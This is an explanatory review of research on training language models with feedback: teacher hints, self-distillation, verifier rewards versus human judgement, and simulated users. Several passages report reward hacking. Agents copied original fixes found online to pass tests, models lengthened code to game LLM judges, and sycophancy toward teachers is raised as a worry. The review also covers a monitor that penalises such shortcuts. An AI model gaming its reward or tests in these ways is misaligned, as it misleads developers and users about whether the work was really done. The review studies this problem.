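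The researchers then trained Gemma 3 12B, a model without a long reasoning phase, on olympiad problems. Its first answers improved about as much with RL²F as with single-turn training, and RL²F's lead grew with each turn of hints. The ability also carried over to programming, where single-turn training on the same maths problems barely helped.

After RL²F training on a private set of hard maths problems, Gemini 2.5 Flash nearly matched the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro on HardMath2 when both received hints. Klissarov and colleagues also tested the trained Flash with a teacher in three domains outside mathematics. Linguini is a set of puzzles about unfamiliar languages. The table shows the percentage solved.

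| Test | No further training | Single-turn training | RL²F |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI (grid puzzles) | 20.5 | 20.5 | 23.6 |
| Codeforces (programming) | 33.3 | 32.8 | 37.0 |
| Linguini | 42.0 | 42.4 | 56.0 |
| Average | 31.9 | 31.9 | 38.9 |

RL²F did best on all three, but Linguini accounts for almost two thirds of its average lead over single-turn training.

In the last experiment of this kind, the model acted without the teacher in ten environments, including mazes, Wordle, poker and conversations about films. The paper reports average scores of 51.7 for RL²F and 46.5 for single-turn training. The ten printed scores average 53.5 and 48.3, but the gap is about the same. More than half of the gap comes from Only Connect Wall, a game about sorting words into groups, where RL²F scored 72.0 and single-turn training scored 44.8. On the other nine tasks, RL²F led by an average of 2.8 points.

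RL²F also lost on some tasks. It scored lower than Gemini 2.5 Flash without further training on a code-editing test (18.7 against 21.3) and a word-chaining game (35.5 against 36.5), and lower than single-turn training on circuit decoding (26.4 against 31.9). Klissarov and colleagues call the use of feedback a fundamental ability that generalizes far beyond mathematics. The results support some transfer, but the amount varies a lot by task.

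### More help or better use of help

A teacher that can see the solution may help simply by passing it on. To check for this, Klissarov and colleagues searched the teacher's comments for the answer and asked a language model to judge whether each comment revealed the solution. On average, these checks flagged 0.3% of cases.

That figure rules out frequent copying but doesn't measure how much help the hints contain. A search for the answer wouldn't flag the comment "192 is right, but check the division by 7", yet only one answer fits it. By contrast, "try again" leaves six of the seven possible remainders. A student that solves more problems after hints than after verdicts may therefore be using feedback no better than before, because the hints may just have made the problems easier.

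The comparison between training methods partly avoids this difficulty. In the tests on grid puzzles, programming and Linguini, all three versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash had a teacher with access to the solution, so the RL²F version's lead must come from how it used the help, unless it also received better hints. It may have, because a teacher responds to each student's own attempt. In one printed pair of conversations about a differential equation, the teacher told the RL²F model exactly which term was wrong. The teacher told the original model that its outer solutions were correct and to trust them, and that model repeated its answer.

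The ten environments without a teacher are a cleaner test because no comment there could contain the solution. Many of them still test the use of feedback because they respond to each move, for instance by showing which letters of a Wordle guess are right.

*What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?* (Cupiał, Pobłocki et al., 2026) measured the effect of comments separately from that of extra attempts. Thirteen open-weight models served as both students and teachers, without further training, and students had up to ten attempts per problem. In the first condition, the student saw its earlier attempts but no comments. In the second, it commented on its own work. In the third, another model commented, and the researchers picked the best teacher for each student. The table shows the average percentage of problems solved.

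| Problems | Retries only | Own comments | Best teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omni-MATH | 43.9 | 48.6 | 60.5 |
| Codeforces | 52.8 | 57.0 | 68.7 |
| Linguini | 12.0 | 12.6 | 21.6 |
| ARC-AGI | 18.2 | 26.9 | 33.2 |

Good comments clearly helped beyond retries, but retries alone produced about half of the gain. On Omni-MATH, the students gained 36.9 points over their first answers with the best teacher and 20.7 points with retries alone, and the share was similar on the other sets. Choosing the best teacher after seeing the results also somewhat inflates the figures in the last column.

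The choice of student mattered more than the choice of teacher. GPT-OSS-120B gave better first answers than Gemma4-31B on three of the four sets, but Gemma4-31B usually gained much more from feedback and finished ahead. This fits RL²F's premise that using feedback is a separate, trainable ability. Cupiał and colleagues withheld solutions from their teachers in the main comparison because small models tend to give them away, which suggests that RL²F's low rate of leaks depends on a capable teacher.

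None of this shows that RL²F needs feedback in words. Klissarov and colleagues compared it with supervised fine-tuning and single-turn reinforcement learning, but not with retry training that gives only a verdict. In their examples, the original Gemini 2.5 Flash repeated the same wrong answer after each hint and eventually stopped reasoning. UFO reduced such repetition using only "try again" as feedback. Some of RL²F's gain might therefore come from the model learning to change its answer, and some from it becoming more willing to accept what a teacher says, which is why RL²F's developers worry about sycophancy.

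### Learning to write the teacher's comments

In a further experiment, Klissarov and colleagues also trained the student on the teacher's side of the conversation. The student had to predict each of the teacher's comments from the problem and the failed attempts, without the solution that the teacher had used. To do this well, a model must learn to recognise what kind of mistake an attempt contains. After training, the model could attempt a problem, criticise its own attempt and try again.

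This version improved more over successive turns than models without the training. It even did better than the trained student working with a teacher that knew the solution. Klissarov and colleagues call that surprising and suggest that comments based on real solutions gave the model a sounder basis for judging its own work. In Cupiał and colleagues' experiment, untrained models' own comments had only a small effect, which makes it more plausible that this gain came from the training rather than from self-criticism itself.

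Here the model gets feedback during training so that it doesn't need it during use. The finished model doesn't have to be used under the same conditions as in training, as long as it has learned from the comments.

### Feedback that disappears after training

Song and colleagues, also in February 2026, made this the aim of their whole design. In their setting, Reinforcement Learning from Text Feedback (RLTF), the model gets critiques only during training, because the goal is a good first answer in deployment. Training therefore has to carry what the model learns from a critique over into its first answer.

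Their first method is self-distillation. Suppose the model answers the remainder problem with 1, reads a critique and then answers 3. Ordinary multi-turn training makes that second answer more likely when the model has seen the failed attempt and the critique, while self-distillation makes it more likely when the model has seen only the question. The revision prompt helps by telling the model to write a fresh solution that doesn't mention the critique or the earlier attempt.

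If q is the question, a₁ the first answer and a₂ the revision, the update follows

$$\mathbb{E}\,\big[(R(q,a_2) - b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_2 \mid q)\big]$$

where π_θ(a₂ | q) is the probability of giving the revised answer to the bare question, and b is the average reward of the first answers in the group. The choice of b matters because critiques can work too well. GRPO would normally compare the revisions with each other. If 95% of revisions are correct, all eight in a group will be correct about two thirds of the time, and the model will learn nothing from them. But if only two of the eight first answers were correct, b is 0.25 and every correct revision gets an advantage of 0.75. The signal disappears only when the first answers no longer need to improve.

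The update is biased because the model wrote a₂ after seeing the critique but is trained as if it had seen only the question. In theory, a developer could correct this by weighting each revision by the ratio of its probabilities with and without the critique. On AIME problems, the average logarithm of that ratio was 142, a factor of about 10⁶². Weights that large would make training useless, so Song and colleagues leave them out and accept the bias. In their ablations, even capped weights did worse than no weights.

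Their second method, feedback modelling, is close to the last RL²F experiment. The model continues multi-turn training but also learns to predict the critique f of each answer a, with an added loss of

$$-\lambda \log \pi_\theta(f \mid q, a)$$

in the training objective's simplest form, where λ sets how much this task counts. (The developer maximises the reward and minimises the prediction error.) The attraction is that failures also teach something. A model that solves one problem in a thousand needs about a thousand attempts to see a single success, whereas each of those attempts can have a critique.

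Song and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B with up to two turns per rollout and tested its first answers without feedback. In Knights and Knaves, the model works out who is lying. In Binary Matrix, it finds each cell's distance to the nearest zero. The table shows the percentage correct.

| Test | Untrained | Single-turn GRPO | Multi-turn GRPO | Self-distillation | Feedback modelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
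| Knights and Knaves | 5.8 | 37.3 | 35.2 | 80.2 | 88.0 |
| Binary Matrix | 0.1 | 12.5 | 95.0 | 97.6 | 97.8 |
| Shortest Path | 3.4 | 38.5 | 38.4 | 83.0 | 90.5 |
| MATH500, trained on DAPO | 37.6 | 52.6 | 52.3 | 54.8 | 56.7 |
| MATH500, trained on DeepMath | 37.6 | 55.8 | 57.8 | 59.8 | 63.6 |

Multi-turn GRPO used the same critiques but usually improved first answers little, so including critiques in the rollout was not enough. Binary Matrix is a large exception, which the paper's summary of the results omits. The two new methods helped most on puzzles, where the training and test problems came from the same generator. On Shortest Path, the model trained with single-turn GRPO had learned to answer "infeasible" regardless of the map. A critique could correct this by pointing out a legal move, which is information that a score of 0 doesn't contain.

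To test whether the words mattered, Song and colleagues replaced each critique with a sentence stating only whether the previous answer was correct. Self-distillation then did clearly worse, both with and without feedback at test time. Under multi-turn GRPO, the change made little difference to first answers on Knights and Knaves, since what the model learned from critiques was not carrying over to those answers even before the change.

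This is direct evidence that words can teach more than a verdict, but the words came from a much stronger model, a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters. Unlike the RL²F teacher, this critic had no reference solution, so its advantage was skill. It was instructed to give concrete hints and was not forbidden to give the answer. In a Shortest Path example printed in the paper, it listed every cell on the way to the destination, and the student only had to translate the cells into moves. In a maths example, it corrected the student's final sum to 56,841, which was the answer. The student therefore learned partly from the critic's own solutions, much as in ordinary distillation. *Inductive Feedback for Mixed-Policy Distillation* (2026) suggests another way to get better critiques: letting the judge use more computation to reason about an attempt before it comments.

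### Where to use hindsight

Another problem is that when an agent takes many actions, feedback may explain only one of them. *What and When to Distill* (Li, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) studies this in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, and WebShop, a simulated online shop. In its method, SERL, the agent chooses each action without hindsight. After the rollout, a copy of the model is given each action together with what happened next, and training compares the probabilities that the agent and the copy assign to that action.

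Write Δ for the log-probability of an action's token with hindsight minus its log-probability without it. If A is the rollout's advantage, the token's update gets the weight

$$w = \mathrm{clip}\big(e^{\,\mathrm{sgn}(A)\,\Delta}\big)$$

where clipping keeps w between fixed limits. Suppose the agent tries to open a locked drawer, and the copy that sees this fail lowers the token's probability from 0.20 to 0.18. In a successful rollout, the weight is 0.9, so the useless action gets less credit. In a failed one, it is 1.11, so the action gets more blame. The reward decides whether the action becomes more or less likely, and hindsight adjusts by how much. Li and colleagues reduce this adjustment as training goes on, and they add a light imitation loss on the actions alone.

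SERL completed 90.0% of ALFWorld tasks and 80.1% of WebShop tasks, compared with 75.3% and 64.1% for GRPO. An agent trained only to imitate its hindsight-informed copy completed 33.3% and 0%. More hindsight did not always help. The immediate response to an action worked well by itself, and adding a successful example raised the ALFWorld score only to 90.4%. Also showing the copy the rest of the agent's trajectory lowered the score to 76.1%. Attaching feedback to groups of similar states instead of every step changed WebShop success by about a point or less in the best settings. *Multi-Turn Agent Self-Distillation with Compressed Hindsight* (2026) addresses the same difficulty by first condensing the finished trajectory into a separate diagnosis for each turn.

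### Training with words and testing with verdicts

Some methods give the model feedback during training but not once training ends. Their results show that richer feedback can help even when the two conditions differ, but not how much matching them would add. *MulFeRL*, which calls for feedback only when every attempt in a group fails, comes closest to separating the effect of richer feedback from the effect of matching, because it varies the feedback in both training and testing.

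In its main version, GPT-4o describes the main error and how to fix it, and the model writes eight new attempts with this advice inside its reasoning. If all eight succeed, a second loss compares them with the failed attempts made before the advice. Without this loss, average accuracy fell by 3.7 points for Qwen2.5-7B and 2.4 for Qwen3-4B.

The researchers also tried limits of zero to five rounds of advice per problem. Accuracy rose quickly with the first rounds and then levelled off, while training time kept rising. This suggests that the advice helps mainly by getting the model started on problems it had failed. If long conversations were valuable as practice for how the model will be used, later rounds might have helped more.

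The table gives average accuracy over eight maths and science benchmarks. At test time, the models either got no feedback or could revise once after a verdict or a worded comment. In each cell, the first figure is for Qwen2.5-7B and the second for Qwen3-4B.

| Training | No feedback in test | Verdict in test | Words in test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-turn GRPO | 39.6 / 61.2 | 41.4 / 62.7 | 43.8 / 64.8 |
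| MulFeRL with verdicts | not reported | 43.1 / 64.4 | not reported |
| MulFeRL with words | 46.3 / 68.4 | 47.3 / 69.1 | 51.7 / 72.1 |

When tested with verdicts, models trained with feedback in words beat models trained with verdicts by more than 4 points. The spread between runs was about half a point, so chance is an unlikely explanation. This suggests that how closely the feedback in training resembles the feedback in use is not what matters most.

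The same table gives a rough estimate of how much matching contributes. With feedback in words at test time, the word-trained models led single-turn GRPO by 7.9 and 7.3 points. Without any feedback, they still led by 6.7 and 7.1, so about 85% of one model's lead and 98% of the other's was present without any comments. The "no feedback" condition still partly matches training, however, because the format lets the model write advice to itself before it starts. The format alone can't explain the lead, since GRPO did slightly worse when the researchers gave it the same template.

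Part of the richer signal again came from a stronger model. When the researchers spent the same amount on GPT-4o but used it for ordinary distillation, the students reached 44.1% and 66.2%, achieving about two thirds or more of MulFeRL's gain over GRPO. But Qwen3-4B also reached 65.6% with advice from a frozen copy of itself, which was given the failed attempts but no solution. With advice from a 1.7-billion-parameter model, it scored 61.3%, practically the same as GRPO, which suggests that feedback in words is worth adding only if it contains a useful diagnosis.

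The size of the benefit also depends on the method. *MulFeRL* tested Song and colleagues' feedback modelling on its own data. The method scored 39.1% with Qwen2.5-7B, slightly below GRPO, and 62.8% with Qwen3-4B, slightly above it. Neither result is close to the 50-point gains on puzzles, though a competitor ran these tests and used different models and problems.

RL²F's results with Gemma look more like the effect of practicing with hints before being tested with them. Its first answers were about as good as those from single-turn training, and its advantage appeared once the hints began. RL²F rewards a student for succeeding with hints, whereas self-distillation and MulFeRL get more training signal from failures that single-turn training can't use. Practice with hints is therefore a good reason to include worded feedback when users will give hints, but the richer signal from such feedback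 is a reason to include it even for users who read only one answer.

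## Can a verifier's reward stand in for a person's feedback?

Nearly all the feedback in the experiments so far came from answer keys, test suites or language models, even though the aim was to prepare models for conversations with people. Liu, Song and colleagues argue that such feedback is a legitimate substitute for feedback from people.

### The case for substitution

Liu, Song and colleagues think the reward already reflects what people want, so whatever computes the reward can also give the model the feedback a person would have given.

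A verifier can supply feedback at a rate that people can't. With UFO's settings and a limit of five turns, one training update can take 640 verdicts, and 200 updates can take 128,000. By comparison, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, recruited 451 people to talk to a customer-service agent and collected 495 conversations.

A verifier also scores the same answer the same way every time, which people don't. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, asked maintainers of open-source projects to review 47 code changes that the projects had already accepted (*Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*, 2026). They approved only about 68%. Such inconsistency would add noise to the score differences that GRPO learns from.

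The weak point is the "therefore". Let V(q, a) be the verifier's score for an answer and U(q, a) the score that a person would give it. The premise is that V is close to U. But what enters the rollout is a message f, and the conclusion requires that

$$p_{\text{verifier}}(f \mid s, a) \approx p_{\text{person}}(f \mid s, a)$$

where s is the conversation so far. Agreement on scores doesn't guarantee this. Two people may both reject the answer "1" to the remainder problem, one by writing "wrong" and the other by asking how many times 7 goes into 192. They would give the same score, but only the second message points the model to its mistake.

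### Four jobs of feedback

A person's reply implies a score for the model's answer and gives the model information. The person also decides whether the conversation continues, by replying or leaving. Together, many people's replies make up the range of messages the model will receive in use.

The table shows how far a verifier can do each job for three kinds of task. In the customer-service example, the verifier is a program that checks whether the shop's database matches the expected result after the conversation.

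| Job | Maths problem, answer key | Code change, test suite | Customer request, database check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring the answer | Yes, if only the final answer matters | Partly, because tests cover only some of what a reviewer wants | Partly, because it checks the records but not how the agent treated the customer |
| Telling the model something | Only that the answer is wrong | Failed tests and error messages, but no comments on design | No, because the agent needs facts and preferences that the customer has |
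| Deciding when to stop | Yes, during training | Yes for the tests, but a reviewer may want more changes | No, because the customer may have another request or give up |
| Producing the range of messages | One stock phrase | Error reports | No |

The substitution is sound if it meets a condition for each job:

- **Scoring:** The verifier ranks answers roughly as the person would, and continues to do so as the model learns what the verifier rewards.
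- **Information:** The person knows nothing useful that the verifier's message leaves out.
- **Stopping:** The person would continue after the same answers as the verifier.
- **Range:** What the model learns from the verifier's messages carries over to the messages people send.

School arithmetic comes close to meeting the first condition. It meets the second if users know only whether the answer is right, and the third only if they never challenge a correct answer by mistake. On the fourth, Liu, Wang and colleagues found that four wordings of "try again" worked about equally well, but all four meant the same thing. The argument from the reward supports only the condition on scoring, and that condition still needs checking for each kind of task.

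### How accurate the score has to be

A verifier can make many mistakes and still be good enough for scoring. Suppose it accepts a right answer with probability TPR, the true-positive rate, and a wrong one with probability FPR, the false-positive rate. On average, a right answer then earns more than a wrong one by

$$J = \mathrm{TPR} - \mathrm{FPR}$$

In a group of 16 rollouts with 4 right answers, a perfect verifier scores right answers 0.75 above the group's mean and wrong ones 0.25 below it. If the verifier accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, J, the difference between those rates, is 0.6, and the expected differences from the mean shrink to 0.45 and 0.15. Training still pushes in the right direction, but with a weaker signal.

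*Rate or Fate?* (2026) derives the consequence in a simplified model of GRPO in which every answer is either good or bad. If p is the probability of a bad answer, it changes at the rate

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(p)}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

where η sets the speed of learning and σ(p) is the standard deviation of the rewards in a group. As long as the model gives both kinds of answer, every other factor is positive, so the sign of J decides the outcome. Bad answers die out if J is above zero and take over if it is below.

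The results of a programming experiment in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) are consistent with this. The verifier made mistakes at set rates. When it accepted 5% of wrong programs and rejected 5% of right ones, the model's best average test score was 0.892. The score was 0.869 when both rates were 30%, and 0.781, the lowest of all the settings, when both were 50% and J was zero. Moderate noise clearly did not ruin training, but small differences between these scores mean little because they are peaks from runs that used a single random seed.

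Those errors were random, so a model couldn't learn to exploit them, but it can learn to exploit a missing test. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studied the grading errors that weak test suites make naturally. Theory predicts that training won't increase the share of wrong programs that pass if the suite still separates good programs from bad ones on average, and overall it didn't. But close to half of the reward that leaked to wrong programs went to ones with real bugs, concentrated in tasks that developers could have predicted in advance. A suite can therefore have a good average J and still reward mistakes on particular tasks.

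J also depends on what a developer counts as right. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) points out that a correct answer reached through flawed steps is a false positive if the reward should reflect valid reasoning. A model that picks a remainder at random will get full marks on the remainder problem one time in seven. Comparing its answer with the answer key wouldn't reveal the guess, but a teacher could spot it by reading the working.

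### Tests and what people want from code

The premise that the reward already expresses what people want is harder to defend for code. In *The Verification Horizon*, Alibaba's Qwen Team (2026) argues that every verifier is only a proxy for human intent, partly because people often can't state everything they expect until they see a result that lacks it. The team judges verifiers by their scalability (whether a developer can produce the signal cheaply enough for training), faithfulness (how much of the user's intent the signal reflects), and robustness (whether the verifier's judgments remain reliable on unusual inputs and against a model that is learning to exploit them).

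In the team's view, most verifiers have only two of three qualities: scalability, faithfulness to what the user wants, and robustness to gaming. Tests are scalable and fairly robust, but they check only a small part of what the user wants. A language model judge is scalable and more faithful, but a stronger model can learn to game it. Expert review is faithful and robust but doesn't scale. Liu, Song and colleagues assume a verifier with all three qualities, which is reasonable for an arithmetic answer key but not for most other tasks.

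Tests written for one fix may not judge other fixes correctly. The Qwen Team builds training tasks from pull requests, which are proposed changes to a software project. A program separates each accepted change into the fix and its tests, then restores the project to its state before the fix. The tests must fail on the old code and pass on the fixed code. This shows that they can distinguish the original fix from the old code, but another good fix might fail them, and a bad one might pass.

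The team found some task descriptions that consisted of a few words or referred to private Slack discussions. Some tests checked behaviour unrelated to the task or required the program to reproduce a spelling mistake. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise coding evaluations* describes the same problem in benchmarks. The tests in a pull request can be too strict because developers wrote them to check one particular change.

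The Qwen Team had a model judge whether each task's instructions were clear and whether its tests matched them. Judging the match was harder than judging clarity. Against human labels, the best version of the judge identified well-matched tasks with 76% precision and 87% recall. Filtering the training tasks this way improved results on two of three software benchmarks and left the third about the same.

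Even a well-matched test suite checks only the final code. An agent can pass it by finding the original pull request online and copying the fix. In one set of the team's training runs, agents retrieved a solution this way in 4.3% of rollouts. Those rollouts passed the tests 72.3% of the time, compared with 60.0% for all rollouts, so the reward favoured copying.

The team added a monitor that read each rollout's commands, network requests and edits, and lowered the reward when it found signs of a forbidden shortcut. After each stretch of training, another model searched recent rollouts for new shortcuts, and the team added recurring ones to the monitor's list. The table shows average results on three versions of SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software issues.

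| Outcome | Without monitor (%) | With monitor (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the tests without a detected shortcut | 40.22 | 60.53 |
| Passed the tests with a detected shortcut | 28.57 | 0.56 |
| Passed the tests in total | 68.79 | 61.09 |

The last row is the sum of the other two. The unmonitored model scored almost 8 points higher on the tests, although it solved a third fewer tasks legitimately. The monitor both set the penalties and counted the shortcuts, so any shortcut it missed would count as a legitimate solution. Still, the result shows how far a verifier's score can diverge from what people want once a model trains on it.

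Code that passes its tests without cheating may still not satisfy a reviewer. METR had four maintainers review 296 changes written by AI agents from mid-2024 to late 2025, without telling them who or what had written the changes. After adjusting for the maintainers' own inconsistency, METR found that they would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the tests. The maintainers objected to some changes over style or the project's conventions, but to others because they broke other code or didn't fix the problem. In a small check for the opposite error, the tests had rejected a valid change for only 1 of 27 issues.

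The most recent model in that study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so newer agents may do better. The agents also had only one attempt, whereas human developers usually revise their work after a review. METR therefore doesn't treat the gap as a limit on what the models can do. A retry loop based only on tests would have ended half of these conversations while a maintainer still had something to add.

### Real tests and model judges

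If tests are too narrow, a developer might replace them with a language model's judgment. In *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-Turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Wang and Ammanabrolu (2025) compared rewards from tests with rewards from a language model on SWE-Gym, a collection of software tasks. They trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO and changed only the source and form of the reward.

| Reward | Score on SWE-Gym (%) |
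|---|---|
| No training | 4.0 |
| Real tests, 1 if all pass and 0 otherwise | 4.2 |
| Real tests, share that pass | 22.0 |
| Tests written by CodeRM-8B | 7.2 |
| Tests written by GPT-4.1 | 9.3 |

Real tests did best when the reward gave partial credit, but the all-or-nothing version did worse than both judges. This is probably because all attempts in most groups got the same score, which gave no training signal. If a model succeeds on 4% of its attempts overall, at least 72% of groups of eight will contain no success. For a task this hard, the reward's level of detail mattered at least as much as its source.

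The experiment is small, with 90 training tasks and 25 test tasks. Wang and Ammanabrolu label the result a success rate in their table, but elsewhere they say they report the share of tests passed on SWE-Gym. If the result is the share of tests passed, the winning reward was the same quantity as the final score, which gave it an advantage.

The judges wrote their own tests for the code instead of rating it as a person might, so the comparison is between tests from the project's developers and tests from a model. It supports using the developers' tests where they exist, but it doesn't show whether a model could judge the things that METR's maintainers complained about, such as poor style. The Qwen Team had some success using a model to judge web pages. A judge that operated the page in a browser gave a better training signal than judges that looked only at code and screenshots. When the judges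 saw only code and screenshots, the model being trained learned to raise its scores by writing longer code.

### What customers thought and what the reward recorded

Customer service is the hardest place to replace a person's feedback with a verifier's reward, because the customer both supplies information and has opinions about the result. Zhou, Sun and colleagues studied customer service with τ-bench, a test in which an agent handles airline and retail requests. A language model normally plays the customer, and a program gives a reward of 1 if the final database matches the expected one and 0 otherwise.

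The researchers replaced the simulated customer with people. Each of the 165 tasks went to three participants, who read a description of a customer's situation, talked to an agent based on GPT-5.2 and filled in a survey. The survey asked, among other things, whether the agent had completed the task, how efficient and human-like it was, and whether the participant would use it again.

The reward was only weakly related to participants' answers. Participants judged 70.6% of the conversations with a reward of 0 to be successful. They judged 33% of those with a reward of 1 to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. If they judged the other 67% successful, they judged conversations successful about as often with either reward. Their quality ratings were also nearly the same for both groups.

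The paper reports a Cramér's V of 0.168 between reward and perceived success, on a scale from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association). We can also treat the reward as a verifier of what customers consider success. The agent earned a reward of 1 in 63.6% of conversations with people. Combined with the percentages above, this gives a TPR of about 62% and an FPR of about 66%, so J is roughly zero. By the condition in *Rate or Fate?*, we shouldn't expect training on this reward to make more customers feel that the agent had completed their task.

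The reward is still useful, because it measures something else. When participants chose the survey option saying that the agent had not completed the task because of a policy it had clearly explained, the reward was 1 in 81% of cases. The customer didn't get what they wanted, but the agent did what the company wanted, so the participant's verdict and the reward can both be right. Participants also couldn't inspect the database, so some may have been pleased with an agent that had changed the wrong record. The substitution argument therefore needs to specify which people it means by "what people want".

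Faults in the benchmark probably account for some of the disagreement, but nobody has measured how much. Other researchers have found faulty tasks and rewards in this version of τ-bench, and it may reject a valid solution to a customer's problem because the resulting database differs from the expected one.

### Can a language model play the user?

A simulated user could do jobs that a verifier can't, such as answering questions, supplying facts gradually, objecting in its own words and deciding when to leave. Zhou, Sun and colleagues tested how well 31 language models simulate users, giving each the same 165 tasks and the same agent.

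They scored each model on an index from 0 to 100 that averages six parts. Four compare its behaviour with people's, in style, in how it gives information, in how it asks for and expresses clarification, and in how it reacts to errors. The fifth compares how often the agent succeeds, and the sixth compares survey answers. For a behaviour that occurs at rate M in the model and H in people, the score is

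$$100 \times \frac{2\min(M, H)}{M + H}$$

For example, 29.0% of people's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 1.0% of GPT-4o's, for a score of about 7. People were polite in 15.3% of their messages and GPT-4o in 49.0%, for a score of about 48.

Groups of human participants scored 92.7 on the index when compared with each other. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. It did almost as well as people on reactions to errors, but scored only 45.1 on style, where people scored 87.4. Its survey answers also differed from people's. Simulators generally gave complete information early, stayed polite and went along with the agent's mistakes.

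In one task, the user wanted to return an air purifier. When the agent asked for a name and postcode, the human participant typed "Daiki Johnson 80273". GPT-4o, simulating the user, wrote full sentences, volunteered that it didn't remember the order number and finished in three turns, while the person took eight. Such differences affect the agent's success rate, which was 63.6% with people and up to 77.8% with simulators. An agent trained with such simulators gets little practice with the vague or impatient messages that make the job difficult.

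Telling the simulator to behave more like a person did not solve the problem. In a trial on 50 tasks, the researchers asked GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty and show frustration after errors. It became less polite and gave less away at the start, as intended. But it expressed uncertainty in 13% of messages, compared with 6% for people, and its index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

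The human data has limits too. The participants were crowd workers in the United States, mostly English speakers, playing the part of customers. Someone pretending to return an air purifier has no money at stake and may be more patient, or less persistent, than a real customer. GPT-5 also screened the conversations for quality. In a check of 51 conversations, it rejected 6 of the 40 that a researcher had accepted, so the final data may leave out some acceptable but unusual behaviour.

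The behavioural index from the τ-bench study may itself miss serious faults. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) damaged a simulator in ten ways, such as by changing the user's goal, removing requirements or telling it to approve broken work. They checked whether existing quality measures scored the damaged versions lower. The index detected none of the ten faults, and three other sets of measures each detected five or six. One set almost always gave the better score to the simulated users that approved broken work.

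These tests used projects such as building web apps, which differ a lot from customer service, and the researchers were promoting their own measures, which detected all ten faults. But the tests show that a simulator can sound like a person and still accept wrong answers. That would be worse for training than excessive politeness, because the conversation would end when the agent most needed to hear that its answer was wrong.

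Newer simulators have narrowed the gap. *MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter model on real conversations and on users' own explanations of why they sent each message, then rewarded it for 13 difficult behaviours, such as changing the requirements bit by bit or failing to answer a clarifying question. The model beat GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash on the τ-bench index, so the 76.0 no longer represents the best available simulators.

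Phan and colleagues also report that an agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with real users and 82.4% to 84.4% of the time when one of those three models played the user. They describe the agent as GPT-5.5, but Zhou, Sun and colleagues obtained the same 63.6% with GPT-5.2. If both figures come from the same conversations, some of the gap between real and simulated users exists because GPT-5.5 is a better agent than GPT-5.2. When Phan and colleagues used their purpose-built simulators, success rates were within about 10 points of the rate with real users.

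### Assistants trained with simulated users

A simulator could be unrealistic in ways that don't affect how the finished assistant behaves with people, which is what matters for training. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues tested this by training several copies of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen assistant with GRPO, in conversations of up to five turns, and changing only the simulator.

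In the experiment, the simulator wrote the user's messages and could end the conversation, while two other language models scored the whole exchange. Because the scoring rules stayed the same, any difference between the assistants came from the messages they had received and when their conversations ended.

One simulator was an ordinary language model instructed to act as a user with a certain goal. A second began with a real user's opening message, and a third also had a personality, such as "impatient". The last was the same model fine-tuned on users' messages from WildChat, the collection of real conversations. Suh and colleagues compared the trained assistants with the original on WildBench, a set of 1,024 real conversations not in the training data.

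| Simulator in training | Wins against the original assistant (%) | Checklist items satisfied (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (original assistant) | – | 51.1 |
| Role-play | 55.4 | 53.6 |
| Role-play with a real opening message | 59.9 | 56.6 |
| Role-play with a real opening and a personality | 61.3 | 57.7 |
| Fine-tuned on real users | 68.4 | 61.5 |

283 participants worked on a blog post, a piece of creative writing or a personal statement. At each turn, they saw replies from two unnamed assistants and chose the better reply. The assistant trained with the basic role-player won 50.6% of its comparisons with the original assistant, which is no better than chance. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator won 58.1% against the original and 57.3% against the one trained with the role-player.

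The assistant trained with the role-player improved from 68.5 to 88.5 on a 100-point scale when tested with that same role-player. With the fine-tuned simulator as the user, it scored 72.9, compared with 82.5 for the assistant trained with that simulator. The first assistant had mostly learned to handle one kind of user. This is the covariate shift from the original argument for multi-turn training, but here the training already included later turns. Because the role-player's messages were unrealistic, training on those turns did little to improve conversations with people.

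A larger role-player didn't fix this. With a 32-billion-parameter model playing the user, the assistant won 63.3% of its WildBench comparisons with the original, not significantly more than with the 14-billion-parameter model. But enlarging the fine-tuned simulator from 14 to 32 billion parameters raised the assistant's win rate from 68.4% to 75.0%. Suh and colleagues suggest that a more capable role-player writes more fluently without becoming more like a real user, whereas a larger fine-tuned model imitates users better.

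Role-playing simulators sometimes work, though. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey, describes UserRL, a 2025 system that trained agents on tasks such as planning trips and clarifying requests, with language models playing the user. With the best reward design, a mid-sized open model overtook proprietary ones, and tests with people confirmed the result. These tasks have clearer goals than a blog post, so an overly cooperative simulated user may matter less. *MIMESIS* reports that agents trained with its simulator did better with all nine unfamiliar simulators than agents trained with GPT-5.5 as the user. This is encouraging because assistants trained with role-players failed a similar test, but the other simulators may share the same blind spots about people.

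Suh and colleagues' results in maths and coding fit Liu, Song and colleagues' view. The choice between the role-player and the fine-tuned simulator made no significant difference on WildBench in those two categories, but it made a 12.9-point difference in creative writing. Suh and colleagues suggest that success on tasks with a correct answer depends mostly on the ability to solve the problem, so practice with realistic users adds little. But the people in their study only did writing tasks. WildBench also tests a single reply at the end of a stored conversation, so it doesn't test how the assistant would respond if a person rejected its own solution to a maths problem.

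## What does a model learn from a grader that is always right?

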